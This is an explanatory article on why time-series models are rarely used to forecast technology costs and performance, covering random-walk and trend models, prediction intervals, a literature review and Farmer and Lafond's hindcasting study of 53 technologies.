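# Forecasting technological progress with time-series models: why it is seldom done and what limits it

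## What a time-series forecast of technology is

Technology forecasting means predicting what a machine or technique will cost, how well it will work, or how widely people will use it. Governments and companies rely on such forecasts when they plan research, power supply and investment. Most of the forecasts come from experts. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method, a formal way of collecting expert opinions. A panel answers several rounds of questions and sees a summary of the replies between rounds. Experts can share the same error for a long time. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

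A time-series model is a statistical model that forecasts a quantity from its own past values, taken in date order. Using one to forecast a technology requires no opinion about the technology. Shops use such models to forecast sales, grid operators to forecast electricity demand, and central banks to forecast economic output. Forecasters have seldom applied them to the pace of technical progress, partly because of the records available for technologies.

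### Costs, performance and logarithms

A time-series forecast of technology starts from a *performance curve*, a record over time of a technology's cost, such as dollars per watt of solar panel, or of its performance, such as light per watt of electricity. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it let them compare technologies as different as beer and computer memory. They acknowledged that this measure is crude, because no single number captures how good a computer is and the unit itself can change. A transistor inside a modern chip, for example, may perform quite differently from older transistors, which were separate components. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with television sets, which improved so much that their price misses part of the progress.

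Forecasting a technology's cost differs from forecasting its adoption. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) extends the past decline in solar costs to 2050 but not the growth in installations, because at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Deployment has to slow before then. Adoption has a ceiling, so forecasters often fit an S-curve to it, whereas a percentage decline in cost can in principle continue much longer. Forecasting cost with Wright's law does require a production forecast first, because the law relates cost to cumulative production rather than to time. Forecasting the date of an invention is a separate problem. A record of dollars per watt could not have predicted when the first solar cell would be invented, because the record begins only once there is a cell to price.

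Solar power also shows why forecasters work with logarithms. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. On an ordinary chart, the drop from $1,910 to $191 takes up nine-tenths of the height and a later drop from $8.20 to $0.82 is invisible, though both are tenfold drops. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes cover equal distances, so a cost that falls by the same percentage every year forms a straight line.

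The generalized form of Moore's law is the rule that costs behave in roughly this way:

p(t) = p(0) · exp(μ·t)

Here p(t) is the cost in year t, p(0) is the cost at the start, and exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of p(t), then y(t) = y(0) + μ·t, which is a line with slope μ. The slope is negative for a cost and positive for a performance measure. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

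The slope μ is the *drift*, the average yearly change in the logarithm. A fall of 10% a year is a drift of −0.105, because exp(−0.105) is 0.90. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar modules and −0.02 for American milk. The transistor drift means that the price fell by about 39% a year. Rates of improvement in performance vary as widely. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists yearly rates from 3% to 65% across 28 fields of technology.

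### Two models of the same line

Real costs deviate from the line. The usual measure of this deviation is the *volatility*, the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift. In Farmer and Lafond's data it is 0.02 for milk and 0.24 for transistors, so yearly price changes stayed much closer to their average for milk than for transistors. How a forecaster should treat these deviations depends on whether they last, and the two standard models make opposite assumptions about that.

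The *trend-stationary model* is

y(t) = y(0) + μ·t + e(t)

where e(t) is a random deviation with no connection to the deviation of the year before. The cost fluctuates around a fixed line, and a shock in one year leaves nothing behind in the next. The *random walk with drift* is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's value is the previous year's actual value plus the drift μ and a random shock n(t). Applying the equation year after year gives y(t) = y(0) + μ·t + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t), which is the same line plus the accumulated shocks.

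In an invented example, a device costs $100 in year 1, and its price falls by exactly 10% a year, reaching $43.05 in year 9. At that rate it would cost $38.74 in year 10, but a raw material shortage pushes the price up to $50. A forecaster then fits both models to the ten prices.

| Forecast from the end of year 10 | Year 11 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, had there been no shortage | $34.9 | $22.9 |
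| Trend-stationary model, with the shortage | $38.6 | $26.8 |
| Random walk with drift, with the shortage | $46.3 | $34.0 |

Under the trend-stationary model, the bad year is only one of ten points. It raises the fitted line a little and flattens it, so the forecast for year 11 is still near the old path, 23% below the latest price. The shortage affects the random walk's forecast in two ways. The forecast starts from $50, and the estimated drift weakens from a fall of 10% a year to one of 7.4%. The drift changes this much because, as Farmer and Lafond show, the intermediate prices cancel when the yearly changes are averaged, leaving only the first and last prices. If the same shortage had struck in year 5 and passed by year 6, it would have raised the estimated volatility but left the random walk's central forecast unchanged.

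Ten prices are not enough to tell which forecast for year 11 will be closer, because that depends on the shortage. If it ends and the price drops back to $34.9, the fixed line will be closer. If the extra cost stays and the 10% decline resumes from $50, the price will be $45 and the random walk will be closer.

Nagy and colleagues faced this problem with solar electricity. Their cost series ended in 2009, after several years in which higher material prices had raised the cost. They forecast from the average trend line, so their forecast for the first year was well below the last recorded cost. They knew they could start from the last point instead, but kept the fixed line because earlier writers had presented the laws that way and because it gave steadier errors. Two years later, Farmer and Lafond used a random walk on very similar data and found it more accurate on average, especially a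 few years ahead. They could not confirm the choice with the usual statistical test for whether shocks persist, because most of their series were too short for the test to work.

### Intervals, horizons and breaks

A single forecast number is of little use without some idea of how far off it may be. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Its width depends on the *forecast horizon*, the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2013 about 2030 has a horizon of 17 years.

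The two models differ most in how the prediction interval widens with the horizon. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a course note from Southern Methodist University, compares them for a forecaster who knows the drift exactly. Under the trend-stationary model the interval is equally wide at every horizon, because only the final year's deviation matters. Under the random walk it widens with the square root of the horizon. If shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules, both models give a 95% interval one year ahead that runs from 25% below the central forecast to 34% above it. Nine years ahead the trend-stationary interval is unchanged, while the random walk's runs from 59% below the central forecast to 2.4 times that forecast. According to the note, most economists find the constant interval too optimistic, and there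 is no obvious reason why technology should be easier to forecast than the economy. In practice the forecaster must also estimate the drift from a few years of data, which adds an error that grows faster than the square root of the horizon.

Both models assume that the drift is constant. A *structural break* is a lasting change in a model's parameters at some date. For example, the cost of building coal power plants fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. A *regime change* is a structural break caused by a change in how progress is made. If lamp makers replace heated filaments with light-emitting diodes, the yearly gain in light per watt may change permanently, because engineers are now improving a different device. A new safety rule can also change a drift permanently, but that would be a structural break without a regime change.

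Better software does not remove the difficulty. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google trained on a vast collection of time series. In their artificial series with a sudden jump, they put the jump in the history that each method received, reasoning that no method can forecast a break that comes after the forecast date. This makes it possible to see whether a method continues from the new level or returns to the old one. The test is still easy by the standards of technology data, because the jump was ten times the size of the ordinary noise and at least seven observations followed it. The invented example, by contrast, ends with a single high price, and the first year of a new regime would look the same.

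### Why a good fit is weak evidence

How closely a model fits past data is a poor guide for choosing between models. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through the logarithms of all ten prices in the invented series, including the bad year, but its forecast for year 11 is about $450, nine times the price of the year before. The curve fits the shortage as if it were part of a pattern, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

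Serious models can overfit too. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula from the economist William Nordhaus in which cost depends on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well but produced large, erratic errors on years not used in the fitting, so they dropped it from their comparison. Baumgärtner and Farmer see a tendency toward overfitting in the wider literature on renewable energy costs. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, observes that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data would suggest.

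The remedy is to test a model on data that were not used to fit it. *Hindcasting* means making forecasts as if from a past date, using only the data available then, and scoring them against what followed. In the invented series, a forecaster could start at the end of year 6, fit the random walk to the first six prices, forecast years 7 to 10, then move forward a year and repeat. This yields ten forecasts: four from year 6, three from year 7, two from year 8 and one from year 9. Six are exactly right, and the four for year 10 all miss by the same amount.

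The ten scores are weaker evidence than ten independent scores would be, because the four misses come from a single shortage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) warns more generally that hindcasting errors from one technology are not independent of one another. Hindcasting therefore guards against overfitting but adds no new information to a short history.

### Many long series, or one short one

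Forecasters have plentiful data in retail. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest to forecast Walmart's sales 28 days ahead. The organisers supplied 42,840 series, covering 3,049 products in ten stores, with an initial history of 1,913 days. Many series were hard to forecast because they had numerous days on which a store sold none of a product, but every day had an entry and every entry counted the same thing. The history was 68 times as long as the forecast horizon. At that ratio, a ten-year technology forecast would need nearly seven centuries of records. Retail forecasters can also check a 28-day forecast within a month.

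According to Farmer and Lafond, technology series are often only 15 or 20 points long, and the 62 that Nagy and colleagues collected ran from 10 to 39 years. The shortest artificial series in Ebrahim and colleagues' comparison had 24 points. A textbook chapter, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, gives the usual advice to hold back about a fifth of the data for testing, and ideally at least as many observations as the longest forecast horizon. A fifth of 15 yearly costs is three years of data, which is very little evidence of how accurate a forecast will be ten years ahead.

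Baumgärtner and Farmer used about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs from more than 60 countries to test how national costs differ from the world average. They had one short series of world averages for each technology. They judged that any test on those two series "would be meaningless", and relied instead on tests that earlier researchers had run on many other technologies.

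## How seldom it has been done: a review of the published forecasts

Short histories are one reason forecasters seldom apply time-series models to technology. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed the published forecasts, setting their search terms and selection rules in advance. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for English-language studies from 1990 to 2022 that forecast a technology by extending a line or curve fitted to its past data.

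The searches returned 5,498 results. The reviewers rejected 5,171 of them based on the title or abstract, read the other 327 in full and kept 25. To qualify, a study had to describe its method and data and measure its forecasting error on a hold-out sample, meaning data not used to fit the model. The oldest of the 25 dates from 2005, so none came from the first fifteen years of the period.

### Three studies, or twelve

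By the reviewers' own classification, ten of the 25 studies used a time-series method. Six of the ten used one or both of two standard families. *Exponential smoothing* forecasts the next value from a weighted average of past ones:

S(t) = α·X(t) + (1 − α)·S(t−1)

Here X(t) is the latest actual value, S(t) is the forecast for the next period, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.3, the latest value gets 30% of the weight, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Other versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

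*ARIMA* models (autoregressive integrated moving average) usually start by replacing the series with its changes from one period to the next. They then predict the next change from recent changes and forecast errors. The random walk with drift, one of the simplest ARIMA models, predicts that the next change will equal the average change.

| Quantity forecast | Kind of measure | Time-series method | Published |
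|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of 62 technologies | Cost | Three random walks | 2012 |
| Costs of 53 technologies | Cost | Random walk with drift | 2016 |
| Lifespan of deep-space craft | Performance | ARIMA | 2021 |
| Power efficiency of white organic LEDs | Performance | Grey model | 2011 |
| Yield of genetically modified cotton in India | Performance | Grey model | 2022 |
| US patents on lasers | Count | ARIMA | 2017 |
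| US patents in three fields of data processing | Count | ARIMA, exponential smoothing | 2015 |
| Patents on two welding techniques | Count | ARIMA, exponential smoothing | 2021 |
| Scientific papers on robotics | Count | ARIMA | 2021 |
| Medical papers that use certain terms | Count | Exponential smoothing | 2011 |

Half of the ten did not forecast cost or performance at all. They forecast how many patents or papers would appear.

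Of the other five, two used a *grey model*, a technique for very small samples that fits an exponential curve to the running total of the data. One of them, the study of organic LEDs, fitted its model to data from 1999 to 2002 and tested it on data from 2003 to 2006. Of the remaining three, the studies of 62 and 53 technologies share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, and both take their data from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The third is the spacecraft study by Howell and colleagues, and Howell also co-wrote the review. The more accurate of the spacecraft study's two models was an extended ARIMA that used other variables besides past lifespans.

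The number is higher under a broader definition. A straight line through the logarithms of a cost, with random deviations around it, is the trend-stationary model, although Tsai and colleagues class Moore's law as a growth curve and straight-line regression as machine learning. If such fits count, twelve of the 25 studies forecast a cost or performance measure from its own past, including Sevilla and Riedel's regression on quantum computers. Several of the twelve fitted Moore's law only to compare it with a model the researchers preferred.

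### What the count can prove

The ratio of 25 to 5,498 does not show that forecasters have tested fewer than one technology forecast in 200. More than half of the results (3,039) came from two searches that required only a word like "technology" and a word like "forecast" in the title, so a paper about new technology for weather forecasting would match both. The reviewers also excluded theses, book chapters and all studies of adoption. The 302 papers that they read in full and rejected may include time-series forecasts that nobody had tested.

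The review also missed relevant work. Its 25 papers do not include Nagy and colleagues' comparison of forecasting laws, although that study scored forecasts on years not used to fit the models and the reviewers cite it in their discussion. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which François Lafond and colleagues published within the same period, is also missing, although it too tested its forecasts by hindcasting. The search terms may explain these omissions, since most were variants of "technology forecasting", and researchers who study costs often write about "learning curves" or "experience curves" instead.

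Time-series methods are not rare among the 25 studies. Tsai and colleagues counted 72 uses of a method, including 28 of growth curves and 18 of time-series methods, and their abstract describes both as still popular. The study of welding patents inflates the second figure because it tried five time-series methods. Yet elsewhere in the review, they write that forecasters do not often use time-series models for technological progress.

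Both statements can be true if tested forecasts of any kind are rare and time-series models are common among the few that exist. But the review supports the second statement by citing an engineering paper, *Generating Technology Evolution Prediction Intervals With Bootstrap Method*, by Zhang, Allaire and colleagues. The review's own count supports only a narrower claim, that few researchers have forecast a technology's cost or performance with a statistical model of its history and then checked the forecast against data the model had not seen.

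### Planners and panels

Time-series forecasts of technology are rare partly because the field began by asking experts. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern field to *Toward New Horizons*, a report that a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The American government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily, and it put the question to experts. RAND's later Delphi panels answered anonymously, so that a forceful speaker could not sway the rest. In a study reported in 1964, RAND asked a panel to list scientific breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, a question that could not be answered from a series of past values.

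Private companies took up technology forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasters who had data often fitted growth curves to judge when a product was nearing maturity and a newer one might replace it. They also extrapolated trends, a method that *Technological Forecasting*, a 1980 overview of the field, lists among the "old standbys" still in wide use.

Forecasters had long drawn trend lines through technology data, but they less often modelled how actual values scatter around the line. Without such a model, a line gives no prediction interval. As late as 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote that prediction intervals for technology had received "scant attention".

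The systematic statistical work is recent, and much of it comes from one group. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together about a decade of research at Oxford on time-series models for performance curves. The older literature that Lafond cites goes back to S. C. Gilfillan's 1937 article "The Prediction of Inventions".

These dates are well documented. That the field's early habits kept later forecasters away from time-series models is only an inference, but it is plausible because experts and models are good at different things. Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. A defence ministry that wants to know whether a rival can build a particular weapon at all therefore has good reason to ask experts.

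Some people also doubted that anyone could forecast innovation. Farmer and Lafond themselves raise the objection that forecasting an innovation can look like a contradiction, because an innovation is new and unexpected. The objection is much weaker when a product such as the solar cell is already familiar and only its price is being forecast. We can only guess how many forecasters it put off.

### Methods tested on business data

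According to Tsai and colleagues, Robert Brown, Charles Holt and Peter Winters developed exponential smoothing in the 1950s and 1960s to forecast stock requirements. Much of the later evidence about which forecasting methods work best comes from competitions, in which the organisers usually hold back the end of each series and score the entrants' forecasts against it.

In the first five months of 2018, entrants to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* had to forecast 100,000 series. *N-BEATS* (2019), a paper about a neural network for forecasting, gives the breakdown by subject:

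| Category | Number of series |
|---|---|
| Micro (such as single firms or products) | 25,121 |
| Finance | 24,534 |
| Macro (whole economies) | 19,402 |
| Industry | 18,798 |
| Demographic | 8,708 |
| Other | 3,437 |

There is no category for technology. The earlier M3 competition didn't have one either; the International Institute of Forecasters lists its 3,003 series under the same six headings. Some of the series may still have covered technology, since "industry" could include the output of electronics factories.

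*The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) surveys 17 major competitions held over four decades, none of which was about technological progress. The specialised ones covered subjects such as shop sales, electricity demand, tourism, web traffic and restaurant visits. The closest was a 2014 energy competition, which included forecasting how much electricity wind and solar plants would produce, but not what they would cost.

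One reason, Makridakis and colleagues suggest, is that the data in a competition on technology would be "naturally limited over time". But short series cannot be the whole explanation, because many technology series are longer than the shortest ones used in the M4 competition. M4 included 23,000 yearly series, and *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that some gave entrants as few as 13 past values.

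The number of series matters more. The M4 organisers could draw at random from a database of 900,000, so an odd result on one short series hardly affected the overall score. Nagy and colleagues had only 62 series. The M4 entrants also forecast yearly series only six years ahead, whereas energy planners need cost forecasts for decades ahead.

A method that works well on business data may also be wrong for technology. Holt's version of exponential smoothing extends the latest trend indefinitely, and Agathangelou and colleagues note that it tends to forecast too much growth at long horizons. The usual remedy is to *damp* the trend, so that each step is smaller than the last and the forecast levels off. Damped methods have done very well on business data, and one was part of the M4 benchmark, which only 17 entries beat.

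Solar modules are an example of how much damping could change a technology forecast. Farmer and Lafond's drift of −0.10 a year, extended for 20 years without damping, brings the cost down to 14% of its starting level. If each yearly step is instead nine-tenths the size of the one before, starting at −0.09, the cost is still at 45% after 20 years and never falls below 41%. Levelling off is often a sensible guess for a shop's sales, but for solar modules it would have meant repeatedly forecasting, over several decades, that the decline was about to fade.

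Business forecasters developed and tested their methods on business data, which is well documented. This may have discouraged people from using those methods on technology, but that is only an inference. Anyone could have tried ARIMA on the price of solar modules, but they would have had little evidence about which version to choose or how far to trust it.

### Uneven dates

Zhang and colleagues give a more technical reason. Standard time-series methods assume evenly spaced values, but data on technology usually have irregular gaps because a new data point appears only when someone releases a new machine. The studies in Tsai and colleagues' review contain many such records, including those of 26 American fighter jets between 1944 and 1982 and 24 airliners between 1965 and 2007.

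At least with the random walk with drift, a forecaster can allow directly for the gaps between observations. Under that model, two observations four years apart should differ by four times the yearly drift. Shocks build up over the gap as they do over a forecast horizon, so a yearly standard deviation of 0.15 becomes 0.30 over four years. But allowing for gaps takes extra work, and standard software generally expects one value per period.

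Zhang and colleagues used a different solution, the *bootstrap*. A computer draws many artificial data sets from the real one and fits the model to each, and the spread of the resulting forecasts gives a prediction interval. Their intervals contained every data point in the hold-out samples for computer processors and passenger aircraft. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because they had also used a hold-out sample to decide how wide the intervals should be, and each test covered only about four years.

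Five of the 25 studies forecast when a machine with given features would appear, rather than its features at a given date. One fitted a regression to 27 battle tanks from 1941 to 1978, with the gun, horsepower, weight and crew size as predictors. It estimated the release years of 11 later tanks with an average error of 3.3 years. This method works with irregular gaps between dates because the dates are what it predicts. But it is not a time-series forecast, because the forecaster has to know the features of the future tank.

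### Units that stay the same

A series is useful only if it measures the same thing throughout. Electricity comes close, because a kilowatt-hour, the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, is the same amount now as it was in 1950. But a kilowatt-hour available on demand is worth more than one available only when the sun shines.

Television sets are much harder. Suppose that a shop sells a 40-inch set for $400 one year and a 50-inch set for $400 the next. The price on the label has not moved, yet the customer gets more television for the money. Statisticians deal with this by *quality adjustment*, which means estimating what the price would have done if the product had stayed the same. One common technique, *hedonic regression*, uses the prices of many different sets to estimate the value of each feature:

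ln(price) = a + b·(screen size) + c·(other features) + d(year)

The last term, d(year), is the part of the price that depends only on the year of sale. Its year-to-year change is the quality-adjusted price change, which a forecaster can use as the time series.

If each extra inch adds 2% to the price, ten inches add about 22%. The adjusted price of a television has then fallen by 18% in a year, a drift of −0.20. If an inch adds only 1%, the adjusted price has fallen by 9.5%, a drift of −0.10. After ten years, the adjusted price would be 14% of its starting level at the first drift and 37% at the second. The raw prices are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the value the statistician gives to an inch of screen.

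New features are also hard to value. When the first internet-connected televisions went on sale, there were no earlier prices from which to estimate what the connection was worth.

Forecasters can track performance instead of price, but they then have to choose a measure. The study behind the step-and-wait model used whichever attribute mattered most to customers. Sevilla and Riedel combined two measures of quantum hardware into a single index. Different measures can give different drifts for the same technology.

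The measurement problem is well established, and the scarcity of ready-made data supports the inference that it has put forecasters off. The two largest cost studies in the review both relied on the Santa Fe database. INET Oxford, where Lafond works, now plans a public collection of data on technological change, which Our World in Data will host. It will cover the energy transition and the spread and performance of artificial intelligence.

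### Patents and papers as substitutes

Counting patents or papers avoids both the gaps and the changing units. Patent offices date every patent, so a researcher can produce a complete monthly series for almost any field, and the unit stays the same throughout. Eight of the 25 studies forecast such counts, five of them with time-series methods. The study of laser patents used 372 months of data for fitting and another 93 for testing, far more than a typical cost series has.

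Some counts give a shorter record. The robotics study used yearly numbers of papers, with 21 years for fitting and three for testing. No method was clearly best on the longer series. In the study of data-processing patents, no model did best in all three fields. An ARIMA model was the most accurate for one of the two welding techniques, and an S-curve was the most accurate for the other.

ARIMA models forecast both the monthly counts and the running total of the laser patents more accurately than an S-curve did. The running total is easier to forecast, however, because most of the patents in it existed before the forecast began. Suppose a field has 10,000 patents and gains 100 a month, and a forecaster predicts 120 a month. After a year, the forecast of new patents is 20% too high, but the forecast of the total is only 2% too high.

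The larger difficulty is that counts of patents and papers reflect how much research people are doing and how often they publish or protect it. The counts can rise because a technology is improving quickly, but also because a government has increased research funding or companies have decided to patent more of their work. A count also gives a trivial patent the same weight as a breakthrough. Even with a perfect forecast of the number of laser patents, a buyer would not know what a laser will cost or how powerful it will be.

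## Fifty-three technologies and one error formula

Records for individual technologies are short, so Farmer and Lafond made forecasts for 53 technologies and pooled the errors. Pooling makes sense only if forecast errors for milk are relevant to those for transistors, so they assumed that every technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, and that technologies differ only in their drift and volatility. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that this is "a bold assumption".

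Even with pooling, the central forecast for each technology uses only that technology's own prices. For solar modules, for example, the other 52 technologies only help estimate how far such forecasts tend to miss.

### Two sources of error

Suppose a forecaster in year t has the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of a cost and wants a forecast for τ (tau) years ahead. The estimated drift, μ̂, is the average of those m changes, and the forecast is

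forecast = y(t) + μ̂·τ

If the cost follows a random walk with drift, it will actually reach

y(t+τ) = y(t) + μ·τ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error:

error = τ·(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The shocks n(t+1) to n(t+τ) all lie in the future. Each has variance K², where K is the technology's volatility. If they are independent, their sum has variance τ·K².

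The rest of the error comes from past shocks, which pushed the estimated drift away from the true one. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster then applies the same mistaken drift to every year of the forecast, which multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

variance of the error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ²/m exceeds τ once the forecast horizon τ is longer than the history m. With five past changes, an error in the estimated drift is therefore a bigger concern than future shocks for forecasts more than five years ahead. With 33 past changes, the threshold is 33 years.

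### Putting milk and transistors on one scale

Forecast errors can't be compared directly across technologies because some costs are more volatile than others. After one year, a forecast error of 0.10 in the logarithm of cost is five times the volatility of milk but less than half that of transistors. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's volatility, estimated from the same m changes as the drift.

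A volatility estimated from five changes can be far from the true one, and overestimates and underestimates do not cancel. An estimate of half the true volatility doubles the normalized error and quadruples its square, while an estimate of twice the true volatility cuts the square to a quarter. The average of 4 and ¼ is more than 2, so uncertainty about the volatility makes the normalized errors larger on average.

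If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the size of this effect is known exactly. Dividing the normalized error by the square root of τ + τ²/m gives a quantity that follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal curve, and its variance is (m−1)/(m−3). The average squared error, in units of the estimated volatility, is then

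normalized mean squared error = (m−1)/(m−3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The factor (m−1)/(m−3) is 2 for five changes and only 1.07 for 33. For three changes it is infinite, so the method needs at least four changes.

| Forecast ten years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, τ | 10 | 10 |
| Error in the drift, τ²/m | 20 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 30 | 13.0 |
| Factor for the estimated volatility | 2 | 1.07 |
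| Normalized mean squared error | 60 | 13.9 |
| 95% interval if the estimated volatility is 0.15 | 0.10 to 9.8 times the forecast | 0.33 to 3.0 times the forecast |

A ten-year forecast based on six yearly prices is therefore almost useless for a technology as volatile as solar modules, even if the model is exactly right. One based on 34 yearly prices is imprecise but informative.

The rescaled errors can be pooled because their Student distribution depends on m but not on the drift, the volatility or the horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors from a one-year forecast for milk and a twenty-year forecast for transistors belong in the same histogram.

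The central forecast is a median, so the cost is equally likely to end up above or below it. The average cost over all possible futures is higher, because a cost can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. Farmer and Lafond note that uncertainty about the drift makes this average grow without bound at very long horizons, which is partly why they forecast the median.

### From 66 series to 6,391 forecasts

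Most of the data came from the Santa Fe database, whose compilers had mainly collected whatever series they could find. Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, such as ethylene and aluminium. The others include computer memory, wind turbines, Japanese beer and DNA sequencing.

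Among these technologies, the ones that improved faster also fluctuated more, so those that improved fastest have the widest prediction intervals. A straight-line fit gives a volatility of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a drift of −0.05 corresponds to a volatility of about 0.06 and a drift of −0.50 to one of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

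To test the formula, they hindcast each series from every possible date, using a moving window of six prices (five yearly changes) and horizons of up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They knew that five changes were too few for good forecasts, but a longer window would have left fewer errors to study.

The 6,391 hindcasts provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would. They come from only 1,002 prices across the 53 series, and overlapping hindcasts of one technology share many of the same shocks.

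Long series also supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts, because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length. The series lengths in Farmer and Lafond's list imply that milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of the forecasts, about a fifth. Milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, computer memory and solar modules together supply more than half. At a horizon of 20 years there are only 121 forecasts, from nine technologies, and 54 of them are for milk.

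Farmer and Lafond checked whether this imbalance mattered. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time dropping about half of the technologies at random, and the errors still grew with the horizon in the same way. These checks make it unlikely that milk alone produced the result, but they cannot make up for the shortage of long series.

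Because the forecasts overlap, the usual significance tests do not apply, so Farmer and Lafond compared their results with simulated data. They generated 53 artificial series with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, but with costs that followed the model exactly. They ran the same forecasting exercise on these series and repeated the whole procedure thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how far the errors can differ from the formula by chance when the model is true.

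The simulation generated each artificial series separately, whereas many real chemical makers buy the same fuels and go through the same recessions. If their costs move together, the 39 chemical and metal series contain less independent evidence than 39 simulated ones, and the simulated range is too narrow.

### Why the shocks had to be correlated

The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the normalized squared errors were about twice as large as the simple random walk predicted. This gap was far outside the range of the simulations.

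Farmer and Lafond responded by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

In this formula, v(t) is the new shock in year t, and θ (theta) is the fraction of last year's shock that is added again this year. With θ at 0.63, a shock that raises the logarithm of a cost by 0.10 this year raises it by a further 0.063 next year. Changes that reinforce each other take the cost further from its expected path than independent changes of the same size. At long horizons, this multiplies the variance of the errors by roughly (1+θ)²/(1+θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. For a ten-year forecast from 33 changes, the normalized mean squared error rises from 13.9 to about 25.

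Some correlation is to be expected because many of the yearly costs are averages over the year, and Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk makes its successive changes correlated. If a cost's daily changes are independent, its yearly averages behave roughly as if θ were 0.27.

That is close to the average estimate from the individual series. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ for each technology from its full record, eight estimates were almost exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the estimation had failed. The other 45 averaged 0.27, and 35 of them were positive. Weighting the technologies by the number of forecasts they contributed gave an average of 0.25.

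With a value of 0.25, the model still predicted errors that were too small at horizons of one to six years, and the pooled errors did not fit the Student distribution. At most about 1% of the simulated data sets deviated from that distribution as much as the real one did. Farmer and Lafond therefore tried a range of values and chose 0.63, which produced simulated errors that best matched the real errors over all 20 horizons. With this value, between 16% and 21% of the simulated data sets deviated at least as much as the real one, depending on how they measured the deviation, so they accepted the model.

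They used one value for every technology because five yearly changes are far too few to estimate a correlation for each. Even the full records gave estimates scattered between −1 and 1. A fixed value is probably wrong for most technologies, but it adds less error than separate estimates that are mostly noise.

The correlation widens the prediction interval but does not change the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond tried using θ to improve the forecasts, but this reduced the errors by only a few per cent, even for forecasts one year ahead.

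Farmer and Lafond considered two other explanations for the large errors. Occasional extreme shocks would have increased the errors mainly at short horizons, but the actual errors were too large at every horizon. *Long memory*, in which the influence of shocks fades very slowly, would have made the errors grow faster with the horizon than they did. Before looking at the data, Farmer and Lafond had thought long memory highly plausible.

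### What the 0.63 may be hiding

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors, so the match is weak evidence that carried-over shocks are the true cause. They reply that a single number had to fit 20 horizons at once and could easily have failed. This is a fair point, but the simple random walk already predicted errors that grew in roughly the right pattern. Mostly, its predicted errors were too small at every horizon, and a higher θ makes them larger.

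The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that θ also compensates for something else. Drifts may change over time, which would increase the forecast errors without necessarily producing much correlation between one year's change and the next. The gap may also come from poor estimates of θ. Farmer and Lafond warn that estimates from short series are so poor that averaging them over many technologies may not solve the problem.

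*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a follow-up on 51 of the same technologies, strengthens the suspicion about changing drifts. Lafond, Farmer and colleagues added production data to the model and again looked for the θ that best matched the errors. They found values around 0.4, but the best value depended on the window length and the longest horizon. A true constant would not vary with these choices, and they took this as a sign that the model was misspecified or that its parameters changed over time. They instead used averages of the individual estimates, including 0.23 for the random walk in their solar forecast. At long horizons, using 0.23 rather than 0.63 makes the prediction interval about 13% narrower on a logarithmic scale.

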